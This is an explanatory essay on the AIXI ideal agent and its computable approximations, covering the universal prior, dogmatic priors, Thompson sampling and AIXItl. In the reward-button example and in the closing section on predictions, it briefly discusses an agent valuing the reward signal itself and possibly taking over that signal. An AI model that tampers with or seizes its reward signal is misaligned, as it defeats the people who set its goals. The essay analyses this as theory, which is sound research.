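# AIXI and its approximations: would a practical learner behave like the ideal one?

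## What AIXI is and how it chooses an action

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns about them from experience, and chooses actions to maximize the reward it expects. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. Nobody can run AIXI, because no computer could finish the calculation it requires. It serves as a precise description of what an ideal agent would do if it learned from every clue and had unlimited time to think. Researchers have since built computable agents meant to approximate it, and people trying to predict how advanced AI will behave often draw conclusions about such agents from AIXI. Whether those conclusions hold depends a good deal on how AIXI works.

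The definition of AIXI combines two older theories. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff developed a general method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. As *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) stresses, this method solves the problem of *passive* prediction, in which the prediction does not affect what happens, just as a weather forecast does not change the weather. Sequential decision theory, based on equations that Richard Bellman published in 1957, deals with action but assumes that the agent already knows how its environment responds. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter used Solomonoff's method to predict an unknown environment and decision theory to choose actions in it. His 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, develops the result at length, and *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*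 (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a gentler textbook.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

Time is divided into numbered cycles. In cycle *k*, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. The reward is a number, and nonzero rewards may be rare. For example, a chess-playing agent might get +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing one, and 0 after every other move. The literature calls the observation and reward together a *percept*. The full record of actions and percepts so far is the *history*.

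Reinforcement learning is the study of agents in this position. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to work out from its rewards which actions are good. The environment is everything outside the agent, such as a maze, an opponent or a trainer with a button. The environment rewards the agent and not the reverse because, as Hutter (2003) explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, humans will eventually be part of the environment and want to dictate to the agent what is good and bad. Hutter models agent and environment as two separate machines that exchange symbols and cannot read each other's working memory, an assumption that no physical robot meets.

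A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The *value* of a policy in some environment, at some point in a history, is the total future reward expected from following it. A *value function* assigns such a number to each situation, or to each action available there. An agent that cared only about its next reward, rather than the total, would play chess very badly, because almost every move in a game brings a reward of 0.

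Most reinforcement learning methods simplify the problem by assuming that the environment has a manageable number of states, to which the agent returns repeatedly. AIXI instead treats its entire history as its state. Because the history only gets longer, no state occurs twice in AIXI's lifetime, so it has to generalise from past situations that were never exactly the same as its current one.

### Simplicity, counted in bits

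An agent that knew its environment could compute the value of every policy and choose the best one. Hutter acknowledges that this case is unremarkable. The hard question is what an agent should expect of an environment it knows nothing about.

Solomonoff considered every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gave the simpler ones more weight. He measured simplicity by program length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. It is named after Andrei Kolmogorov, who proposed it as a measure of information in 1965. A very short program can produce a string of a million ones, but no program for a million random digits is much shorter than the digits themselves.

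To turn lengths into probabilities, imagine feeding the machine a program written by fair coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of 3 bits is 1/8; for 4 bits it is 1/16. Each extra bit halves the weight. The *universal prior* of a string *x* is the probability that a machine fed in this way prints something beginning with *x*, which is the sum of the weights of all the programs that do so:

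$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is the machine, *p* a program, ℓ(*p*) its length in bits, and the star stands for any continuation. Hutter also credits Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the facts, and William of Ockham, who taught that one should prefer the simplest. The universal prior combines these ideas by including all such hypotheses and giving simpler ones more weight. The prior depends on the choice of machine, since a program that is short in one language may be longer in another. Hutter treats this dependence as minor, though Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, notes a later result that a perversely chosen prior can make AIXI perform arbitrarily badly.

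AIXI learns by Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. If a program makes definite predictions, AIXI discards it when a prediction is wrong, and the remaining programs keep their weights relative to one another. If a hypothesis gives only probabilities, AIXI multiplies its old weight by the probability it gave to the percept, then divides by the probability the whole mixture gave to that percept. For example, a hypothesis doubles in weight if it gave the percept twice the probability that the mixture did.

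Prediction by this method is called *Solomonoff induction*, and it learns fast. Suppose the true sequence is a string of bits whose shortest program is 100 bits long. The predictor's error at each step is one minus the probability it gave to the bit that came next. The squares of these errors, summed over the whole infinite sequence, come to at most ½ × ln 2 × 100, or about 35, so the predictor can rate the true next bit as less likely than not at most 138 times. The guarantee carries over to an agent that acts, but it only ensures that predictions become accurate for the actions the agent actually takes. The agent may stay wrong about the consequences of actions it never tries.

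### The equation

Hutter can write the whole agent in one line. In cycle *k*, with *m* as the last cycle of its life, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and *q* for a program that might be the environment. It is easiest to read from the inside out.

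The innermost sum, on the far right, is computed for one course of events from the first cycle to the last, consisting of the actual history followed by one imagined future. It adds up the weights of all programs that would print exactly those percepts in response to exactly those actions. Programs that contradict the actual history contribute nothing, and AIXI learns only by excluding them in this way.

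The bracketed term is the total reward along the imagined future. AIXI multiplies this total by the weight just computed, so that future counts toward the decision in proportion to its weight.

The remaining part, the alternating maxima and sums, is a planning method called *expectimax*, which works backwards from the last cycle. By then the agent will know everything that came before, so it will take the action with the highest weighted reward, which is why the formula has a maximum there. The agent does not control the percept it receives in the cycle before, so AIXI averages over the possible percepts using a sum. Maxima and sums keep alternating back to the present, where "arg max" returns the best action itself. Chess programs search in much the same way, but they alternate between their own best move and the opponent's best reply, while AIXI alternates between its own best action and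 an average over what the environment may do.

Hutter gives a second form of the definition and shows that it picks the same actions. In this form, AIXI plays out every policy that fits its actions so far against every program that fits its percepts so far. It scores each policy by multiplying the total reward under each program by that program's weight and adding up the results. It then takes the next action of the policy with the highest score, which is the policy that does best on average over all the worlds AIXI might be in.

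Noisy environments need no special treatment, because a random environment can always be described as a mixture of deterministic ones. The weights of the surviving programs do not add up to 1. Dividing them all by the same number would fix most of the shortfall without changing which action AIXI chooses, but part of it would remain because some programs eventually stop printing percepts, and no algorithm can identify all of them beforehand. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare two interpretations of the missing weight, as the chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what comes next. They see no strong argument that the missing weight tends to match any real chance of death.

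### Three programs and two actions

The actual sum runs over infinitely many programs. Suppose instead that only three are consistent with the history so far, with one cycle left in which AIXI can do either A or B.

| Program | Weight | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 = 4/32 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 = 2/32 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |

Action A scores 4/32. Action B scores 2/32 + 1/32 = 3/32. AIXI does A.

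Now suppose a red light comes on just before the choice. Under the 4-bit and 5-bit programs, the light turns red at this point, but under the 3-bit program it turns green, so AIXI rules that program out. A now scores 0 and B still scores 3/32, so AIXI switches to B without having tried A. The observation carried no reward, but it reversed the decision because it eliminated the only program under which A gave a reward.

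AIXI weighs all the programs that fit the evidence, not just the likeliest one. In the table, before the light, if B gave a reward of 2 instead of 1, its weighted reward would be 6/32 against 4/32 for A. AIXI would then choose B, although A is still the better choice under the shortest program. Aslanides describes a relative of AIXI, the "minimum description length" agent, that would still choose A because it follows the simplest hypothesis that the evidence has not ruled out.

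With two cycles left instead of one, and the original table holding in both, the order of maxima and sums starts to matter. If AIXI begins with A and the 3-bit program is right, it gets a reward of 1, then repeats A for another 1. If one of the other programs is right, A gives no reward, which rules out the 3-bit program, so AIXI switches to B and gets 1. Beginning with A therefore scores 4/32 × 2 + 3/32 × 1 = 11/32, and beginning with B scores 10/32 by the same reasoning. An agent that had to commit to both actions in advance could do no better than A twice, for 8/32. The extra 3/32 comes from seeing the first result before making the second choice. An agent that saw the results before choosing either action would score 14/32, but AIXI can't do this because its equation places each maximum before the percept that follows it.

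AIXI also decides when to explore this way. An action that brings in useful information scores higher because it makes better choices possible later. AIXI therefore has no setting for how often to try something new instead of sticking with what has worked, which designers of ordinary learning agents have to choose. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as solving this trade-off implicitly.

### How far ahead AIXI looks

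The one substantial choice the definition leaves open is how much the distant future counts. The equation above uses a fixed last cycle *m*, the *horizon*. Often nobody knows how long an agent will run, so many papers instead use *discounting*, which multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with its distance in time. The most common choice is to multiply by a constant γ, a little below 1, once per cycle of delay. One can read γ as the probability of surviving each cycle.

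Discounting implicitly introduces a horizon. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines the *effective horizon* as the number of cycles after which the remaining rewards can change the total by at most some small amount. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the rewards after the first 459 cycles contribute less than one per cent of the largest possible total.

Wyeth and Hutter give a small example of discounted values. In every cycle, the agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1, or a risky action that ends the interaction with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The reward in cycle *t* is multiplied by 1/2 to the power *t*. Always taking the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, while always taking the risky one is worth only 2/3. The risky action is worth less because it reduces the chance of getting later rewards.

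An agent that values all future rewards equally can put off collecting them for ever if its life has no end. In an example from Hutter, *s* consecutive days of work earn no reward but entitle the agent to *s*² days of holiday, each with a reward of 1. An agent with 110 days to live does best by working for 10 and resting for 100, whereas alternating two days of work with four of holiday would earn only about 73. If the agent lives for ever, one more day of work always earns it a longer holiday, so it keeps working and never collects any reward. Hutter considers several remedies, including a horizon that grows with the agent's age, which he compares to people who plan about as many years ahead as they have already lived. He was unsure whether the choice would prove marginal or central.

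### What AIXI predicts, and what it never stores

AIXI always tries to maximize total reward, whatever it experiences, but it has to learn what brings reward. The candidate programs output rewards in the same stream as observations, and AIXI has to predict both in the same way. *From AGI to ASI* explicitly describes the universal prior as a weighting over environments and reward functions together.

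Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a cleaning robot's floor is clean. One program prints a reward when the floor is clean, and another prints it when the button is pressed. As long as the two events coincide, both programs fit the history, and AIXI counts each in proportion to its weight. A reward has the same value whichever program produces it, so AIXI does not value clean floors in themselves. Aslanides shows how to define agents that value something other than the reward signal, by replacing the reward in the equation with a function that assigns its own score to each percept. AIXI is the special case in which this function returns the reward and ignores the rest of the percept.

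AIXI also recomputes its plan in every cycle. It carries forward only the complete, error-free history, from which it works out again which programs survive, what they predict and which action is best. If the last cycle is fixed, the new plan always agrees with the rest of the old one, so AIXI can equally be described as following a single policy throughout its life. If the horizon moves as the agent ages, the new plan may differ from the old one. In both cases, an action's past success matters only as evidence. If A had been rewarded a thousand times, and the red light then ruled out every program that predicted further reward for A, AIXI would stop choosing A at once.

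AIXI can work this way because no time passes in Hutter's loop while it calculates, and calculating does not reduce its reward. The amount of computation would be enormous even if AIXI were given a complete model of the environment. With two possible actions and two possible percepts in each cycle, planning ten cycles ahead requires comparing 4¹⁰ futures, a little over a million. Hutter has in mind an agent that receives percepts on the scale of video images and may run for about four billion cycles.

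Kim and Lee point out that AIXI is *model-based*, meaning that it builds a model of the environment and plans with it, while the dominant practical methods of reinforcement learning are *model-free*, learning a value function or a policy directly from experience. For a machine with limited computation, storing an estimate of how good A is saves a great deal of planning. But the estimate can persist after the evidence no longer supports it, because a model-free learner typically revises it only when further experience of acting and being rewarded gives it reason to. AIXI has no stored estimate to revise, so it gives up A in the same cycle that the light turns red.

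## Why AIXI is used as a standard for general intelligence

Researchers who treat AIXI as a standard regard it as the best that any learning agent could do, which would let them describe a real agent by how far it falls short of AIXI. They accept that no machine could reweigh every hypothesis in each cycle, as AIXI does.

One reason to use AIXI as a standard is that it assumes little about its environment. Most theoretical work on reinforcement learning assumes that the environment's rules stay the same over time, that its next state depends only on the current state and action, or that the agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI requires only that a computer program could simulate the environment. *From AGI to ASI* adds the widely accepted conjecture that a computer could simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. If the conjecture is true, AIXI's hypotheses cover a vast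 range of physical environments, including ones whose rules keep changing.

AIXI also handles learning and planning in one definition, so it needs no separate rule for when to explore. A designer has to choose only the horizon and the programming language in which AIXI measures simplicity, though the choice of language matters a great deal.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Defenders of AIXI can also point to a score. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned this into a number. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a version with discounted rewards. With the usual weights it reads

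$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here *π* is the policy under test and Υ(*π*) is its score. The sum runs over every computable environment *ν*. *K*(*ν*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so simpler environments get more weight, as they do in AIXI's prior. The last term is the policy's total expected discounted reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose there were only two environments, one with a 1-bit program and weight 1/2, and the other with a 3-bit program and weight 1/8. A policy that earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one scores 0.45 + 0.0125 = 0.4625. A policy that earns 0.6 in the simple environment scores less, 0.3 + 0.1125 = 0.4125, although it earns 0.9 in the complex one.

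No policy can score exactly 0 or 1, because the sum includes an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. A very low score is as hard to get as a very high one, because an agent that reliably received the least possible reward would need to model its environments as well as AIXI does.

AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, because the score is the weighted sum of a policy's rewards over all environments, and AIXI maximizes that sum. The score therefore supports AIXI as a standard only if one accepts that the score measures intelligence. Legg and Hutter argue that it does because many informal definitions of intelligence amount to doing well in some part of this very large class of environments.

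### Pareto optimality and self-optimisation

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. Since every environment has a positive weight, a policy that did at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher weighted sum, but AIXI's weighted sum is already the highest possible. The proof requires only that the weights be positive, so it works for any language.

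A policy is *self-optimising* in a class of environments if, in each of them, its average reward over its life approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter also showed that a Bayesian agent of AIXI's kind is self-optimising in a class if at least one policy is.

That condition is demanding. Suppose that in one computable environment a left-hand door leads to a reward of 1 for ever and a right-hand door to 0 for ever, and that in another the doors are swapped. Whichever door an agent opens first, it fails permanently in one of the two. No policy can therefore be self-optimising in the class of all computable environments, so Hutter's theorem does not apply to AIXI in its full generality.

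The theorem does apply to narrower classes. Leike and Hutter cite a version for discounted rewards that covers *ergodic Markov decision processes*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always return to any state. This version also requires the agent's effective horizon to grow without limit. A constant discount factor such as 0.99 doesn't meet this requirement, because an agent that never looks more than a few hundred cycles ahead may never find a long exploration worthwhile.

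### AIXI as the end of a scale

*From AGI to ASI*, written by a mostly Google DeepMind team that includes both Legg and Hutter, applies these ideas. It describes machine intelligence as a continuum with AIXI as the endpoint. Human-level artificial general intelligence sits at roughly the ability of a median person. Artificial superintelligence sits well above that and must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

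AIXI serves as a theoretical endpoint because extrapolating from current systems may mislead. Superintelligent systems could differ greatly from what present trends suggest, whereas a theoretical limit holds however engineers build them.

AIXI earns the highest average reward under the universal prior, but not the highest reward in every environment. A specialised algorithm may beat it on any particular set of benchmarks, though AIXI eventually wins as the benchmarks become broader. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts untrained, a fair comparison would be with a language model's architecture and training method together. To compare it with a model that has finished training, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data.

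Some algorithms approach AIXI's score from below as they receive more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to keep making steady gains. The theory has been compared to thermodynamics, which does not by itself provide an engine design.

### A language that makes AIXI obey

The strongest technical objection to using AIXI as a standard concerns the language in which AIXI measures program length. It comes from a paper by Leike and AIXI's inventor, Hutter.

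For prediction alone, the choice of programming language matters little. If a new language makes every program 7 bits longer, the bound on a Solomonoff predictor's total squared error rises from about 35 to about 37 for a sequence whose shortest program was 100 bits. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Leike and Hutter show how to build a universal prior around any computable policy, such as "always press the left button". They define an environment that behaves as an ordinary universal mixture predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent deviates, it gets a reward of 0 in that cycle and in every later one, an outcome they call hell. Their new mixture gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. It counts as a universal prior because every computable environment still has positive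 weight. A programming language can produce this prior by making the program for the hell environment very short.

Let ε be 0.01. AIXI then starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the hell hypothesis over the ordinary mixture. As long as it presses left, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no observation can change those odds. Suppose the left button pays 0.3 per cycle on average and the right button would in fact pay 1.

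- If AIXI keeps pressing left, it expects about 0.3 under either hypothesis.
- If AIXI presses right, it expects 0 under the hell hypothesis and at most 1 under the other. The second hypothesis has a probability of only 0.01/1.01, so pressing right is worth less than 0.01.

AIXI presses left forever. It would consider another action only if it expected less than about 0.01 from pressing left. Only pressing right could show that hell does not exist, but AIXI's belief in hell stops it from pressing right. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*.

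A dogmatic prior can severely reduce AIXI's performance. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the prior favours a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows that policy and averages 1/3 per cycle, while an agent that guessed by flipping a coin would average 1/2. Leike and Hutter find that Bayesian agents in general are susceptible to this problem if their hypotheses can be reweighted freely, with the patient agent in an ergodic environment as a notable exception.

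A second construction works when the agent lives for a fixed number of cycles. Suppose there are two possible actions, and every program in the language must begin with one extra bit for each cycle. If a cycle's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it on. All combinations of extra bits have equal weight, so on average every course of action leads to the same predictions. AIXI is then indifferent between all policies, and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

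### What happens to the optimality results

Leike and Hutter use a similar argument to show that Pareto optimality does not separate good policies from bad ones, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, even one that never does anything. To dominate a given policy, a challenger must get different results in some environment, so there must be a history after which the two choose different actions. A computable environment can reproduce this history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action, and 0 forever otherwise. The original policy does better there, so the challenger does not dominate it. The same construction works against every challenger, so no policy is dominated.

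The Legg-Hutter score does distinguish between policies, but the ranking depends on the language used to weight environments. If AIXI uses a dogmatic prior and the score uses an ordinary one, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. AIXI can also score badly with its own prior unchanged, if the score gives nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action forever and rewards any other. AIXI then scores close to 0, while the best policy scores close to 1. With a suitable language, a policy that does nothing scores very close to the maximum.

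AIXI is the most intelligent agent only when the intelligence measure uses the same universal Turing machine as AIXI's prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that no remaining optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and objective, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

How much this matters depends on whether one can rule out the rigged languages. Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural language. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 by looking at how easily universal machines simulate one another, and proved that his method gives no answer. One could require that the language be easy to translate into some reference language and back, but the result would depend on the choice of reference. The dogmatic language might even pass this test, because for ε = 0.01 it adds only about 7 bits to an ordinary program, and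 the ordinary language can describe it briefly if the favoured policy is simple.

### Knowledge in the prior

Some defenders of AIXI accept the theorems but deny that they reveal a defect. They argue that simplicity depends on the language used to measure it, so choosing a language always builds in some knowledge or prejudice. They therefore see no reason to expect a prior of pure ignorance. On this view, an agent with strong grounds to believe that unfamiliar mushrooms are deadly is right not to sample them, and AIXI with a dogmatic prior does the same with worse information.

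The defenders also point out that evidence supplied by someone else can correct the prejudice. In the example with the buttons, a single recorded press of the right button followed by any nonzero reward would rule out the hell environment. AIXI would not press that button itself, but a trainer could add the press to its history. *From AGI to ASI* similarly suggests a possible remedy for the choice of language, which is to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor on it.

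This seems right but incomplete, and it makes the dogmatic prior look less paradoxical. The main point still holds, though. If AIXI's behaviour depends on the knowledge it is given, one can't fully describe what AIXI would do without specifying the prior and the data.

### Thompson sampling

Another reply is to change the agent. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. Whereas AIXI averages over all its hypotheses before it acts, Thompson sampling picks one at random, with probability equal to its current weight, and acts as if it were certainly true. After one effective horizon, it picks again.

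This is enough for the agent to escape the dogmatic prior. With ε at 0.01, the agent picks about one hypothesis in a hundred from the ordinary mixture. Eventually it picks one under which the right button is better, and it presses that button. The reward it receives rules out the hell hypothesis.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is *asymptotically optimal in mean*. This means that the gap between the future reward the agent can expect and the most any policy could expect from the same point shrinks to zero over time, when averaged over possible runs. Equivalently, the probability that the gap exceeds any given size goes to zero. The result holds for any countable class of environments that contains the true one, such as all computable environments. The theorem does not establish that the gap vanishes in almost every individual run, so bad stretches may keep occurring as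 long as they become rare enough. It also gives no bound on how long the agent needs.

A more serious limitation is that the agent is compared only with the best policy "from that same point". If hell is real, Thompson sampling will probably press the right-hand button eventually and fall in. No policy can earn anything from then on, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. *Regret* avoids this problem by measuring how much total reward the agent loses compared with a policy that knew the environment from the start. Leike and colleagues show that regret grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per cycle shrinks towards zero, but only in environments that allow recovery from mistakes and under some minor conditions on the discounting. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the restriction is needed because agents in general environments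 can get stuck in traps, which makes such a guarantee impossible.

With a dogmatic prior, AIXI never learns that the hell it avoids is imaginary. Thompson sampling can correct this mistake, but it is less cautious and may enter a real hell. Leike and Hutter have the same worry about an earlier repair, which adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent. To meet its guarantee, that agent must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. They leave open what a good criterion of optimality would be.

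### An ideal that imitates

All the agents discussed so far maximize reward. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, keeps the universal mixture but no longer defines purpose by reward. He argues that people learn much of what they do from examples and instructions, often without any explicit reward.

In AIXI, a hypothesis is a program that produces percepts in response to the agent's actions, whereas in Ortega's account it is a program that produces the entire record of an interaction, including the actions. Ortega's agent acts by predicting its next action in the record and taking it, but it updates its beliefs only on the percepts it receives. Otherwise it would treat its own choices as evidence. If two programs produced the same percepts in response to any actions and differed only in what the agent should do, the agent would grow confident in whichever one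 happened to match its own past behaviour.

Ortega considers an endless series of questions, each followed by a gap that either the world or the agent fills, depending on a coin flip. When the agent fills a gap, the target is the answer the world would have given if the coin had landed the other way. Ortega proves that the agent's total expected divergence from this target is finite over an infinite run. If the target answers are deterministic, the expected number of wrong answers is also finite. For a fair coin and a world whose program is 100 bits long, the bound is about 69 mistakes. If the coin is biased so that the agent fills nine gaps in ten, the bound is nine times as large, because the agent sees fewer examples for each answer it has to give.

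A badly chosen language harms the agent much less here than it harms AIXI. If the world's program is seven bits longer, the bound for a fair coin rises by only about five mistakes. The world fills half the gaps whatever the agent believes, so the agent cannot block the evidence that would correct its beliefs.

The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot tell in advance who will fill a gap, and the coin does not depend on what the world was about to write. If the agent can distinguish demonstrations from occasions when it has to act, what it learned from the demonstrations may not carry over. Ortega does not claim that the agent earns the most reward, or that it is safe. Its answers are as good as those the world would have given, so their quality depends on its teachers. If the record contains examples of reward maximization, the agent can learn to maximize reward, but as one pattern among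 many.

Ortega argues that, of the two ideals, his is closer to language models, which learn by continuing text. *From AGI to ASI* treats the same training as a limited form of universal prediction, to which designers could add planning to move towards AIXI. Both descriptions fit the training method, but they lead to quite different expectations about what the resulting system would pursue.

### From a high score to a prediction

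An agent's high Legg-Hutter score can be a poor guide to its behaviour. Suppose an agent uses a lookup table of AIXI's actions for every possible history up to cycle 459, then repeats one arbitrary action for ever, regardless of what AIXI would do. With a discount factor of 0.99, later rewards count for so little that the agent's score is within 0.01 of AIXI's. Leike and Hutter use tables of this kind to prove that computable policies can come as close to the top score as one likes.

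To use AIXI to draw conclusions about real agents, we need a definition of closeness to AIXI that covers what an agent does in the situations it actually meets, when it meets them, and not just its average reward over all computable worlds. We also need a stated prior, or a proof that the conclusion holds for any reasonable prior once the agent has seen enough data. An upper bound on reward requires neither, so AIXI can serve as a bound even if it is a poor guide to how real agents behave. To argue that a practical learner would take over its own reward signal because AIXI would, one has to show that how the learner stores and plans with what it knows leads to the same choice.

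## Approximations that plan by search

The computable agents closest to AIXI in design keep both halves of its definition, the weighted mixture of programs and the search through possible futures, and shrink each until a computer can handle it. Hutter worked out what the two halves cost together. He considered a version of AIXI that looks *h* cycles ahead and admits only programs of up to *l* bits that need at most *t* computing steps per cycle. The number of steps it takes to choose one action grows as

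$$(|\mathcal{A}|\cdot|\mathcal{E}|)^{h}\cdot 2^{l}\cdot t$$

where |𝒜| is the number of possible actions and |ℰ| the number of possible percepts. The first factor counts futures and the second counts programs. Ten cycles with two actions and two percepts give about a million futures, as before, and there are also about a million programs of 20 bits, which is less than three characters of text. If each program runs for 1,000 steps, a single action costs about 10¹⁵ steps. Looking one cycle further ahead multiplies the cost by four, and allowing one more bit of program doubles it.

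Hutter thought this version would be useless in practice even if the factor 2ˡ did not matter. It would outperform planners that search every line of play within time *t*, but a chess program that searches this way in any reasonable time plays very badly.

### Computable only in the limit

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove by contradiction that no computer could run the full AIXI, however long it had. If some program could compute AIXI's actions, one could write an environment that runs this program to predict what AIXI will do. The environment would give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent takes the predicted action, and 1 in every cycle once it has done anything else.

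AIXI would always take the predicted action, always get 0, and come to expect 0. But the environment is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it some weight, say 1/1000, and this weight never falls because the environment predicts every percept correctly. Taking a different action is therefore worth at least 1/1000 of the maximum. Once AIXI expects less than that from the predicted action, it must take a different one, which contradicts the assumption that the program computed its actions.

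Some things that no program can compute outright are still *limit computable*, which means that a program can keep producing answers that get as close as one likes to the right one, although nobody can tell how close the latest answer is. For example, a program can work on whether another program will ever halt by answering "no", running it, and changing the answer to "yes" if it halts. The answer changes at most once and ends up correct, but nobody knows whether a "no" is final. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal for a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot even approach anything beyond that.

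AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an endless life, fails this test for at least some programming languages. One difficulty is that two actions can have exactly the same value. A program that estimates both values ever more precisely may never stop changing which action it ranks higher. Either action would do, but the program can't apply a fixed tie-breaking rule until it has established that the values are exactly equal.

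The other source is the programs that stop printing percepts. The original definition counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and another brings 0.01, followed by endless zeros. The definition selects the second action because it ignores the reward of 1. It also makes AIXI's choice depend on whether programs keep printing percepts forever, which is harder to approximate than whether they halt, because a program that has paused may still print another percept later.

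Leike and Hutter fix both problems. They let the agent fall short of the best possible value by a fixed margin, such as 0.01, so it no longer has to detect exact ties. They also count every reward the agent receives, even if the world ends afterwards. With both changes, a limit-computable agent can come within any chosen margin of the best value over an endless life, whatever the programming language. For a life of fixed length, the first change is enough. The margin can also shrink towards zero over time.

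A proof that an agent approaches AIXI in the limit gives no information about what it does after a year of computation, or even a thousand years. In some programming languages, guaranteeing a value within 1/9 of the best would require solving the halting problem, so no program that must eventually commit to an action can do it. Hutter had already warned that this kind of convergence is extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

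### Why no short program can predict everything

Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short program can predict nearly as well as Solomonoff induction, even with unlimited data and computing time, so a designer can't avoid these difficulties by finding one that does.

Legg counts a predictor as having learned a sequence of bits if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. For any computable predictor, he constructs a sequence that it never learns. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the earlier bits, so the predictor is wrong every time. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and a few more instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Random guessing doesn't help much, since a similar construction limits the predictor to about the success rate of a coin flip.

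A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to 10,000 bits must therefore be 10,000 bits long itself, give or take a constant. Legg also shows that a slightly longer predictor is enough. It runs all programs of up to 10,000 bits side by side and follows one that agrees with the data. But it needs to have built in the exact count of those programs that never stop printing, and no general method can calculate that count.

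A short program can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros, because it is right about every bit after the first million. Legg's theorem only rules out a short program that learns *every* sequence up to a high level of complexity, so a short program might still do well in the environments people care about, which may not include one designed to make it fail. The theorem also doesn't require a programmer to write all 10,000 bits by hand, since a system could acquire them by training on other data.

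In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) called the practical methods derived so far from these theories "a mere shadow" of the originals. He asked whether researchers had just not yet found the right way to turn the theories into algorithms. His theorem suggests that part of the gap is permanent. He also found an obstacle in Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent system of mathematics rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. So beyond a moderate level of complexity, there are powerful predictors that mathematicians cannot prove to be powerful.

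### AIXItl

Hutter's own computable agent, AIXItl, relies heavily on proof. It considers programs that are complete agents, with computing time limited to *t* and length limited to *l*. In each cycle, every candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, averaged over the universal prior. AIXItl runs all the candidates and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate.

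A candidate program could win every time by claiming an enormous reward, so Hutter admits only those with a proof that they never claim more than their true value. No program can calculate that value exactly, but one can approach it from below, so there are always some claims that can be proved not to exceed it. Before its first cycle, AIXItl checks whether each string of a fixed length is a valid proof of this kind, and keeps the programs with valid proofs. If a candidate later runs out of time, its claim for that cycle counts as 0.

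For programs of up to *l* bits and a limit of *t* steps, each cycle takes about 2ˡ × *t* steps. With 20-bit programs and a limit of 1,000 steps, that is about a billion steps, which a home computer can run in seconds. With 100-bit programs, about the length of a dozen characters of text, and the same limit, it is 1.3 × 10³³ steps. A machine performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need 40 million years to choose one action.

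AIXItl's preparation takes even more computation. A proof about a program has to be longer than the program, and checking all strings of *n* bits takes about *n*² × 2ⁿ steps. Even if the proofs were only 200 bits long, AIXItl would need about 6 × 10⁶⁴ steps before its first action.

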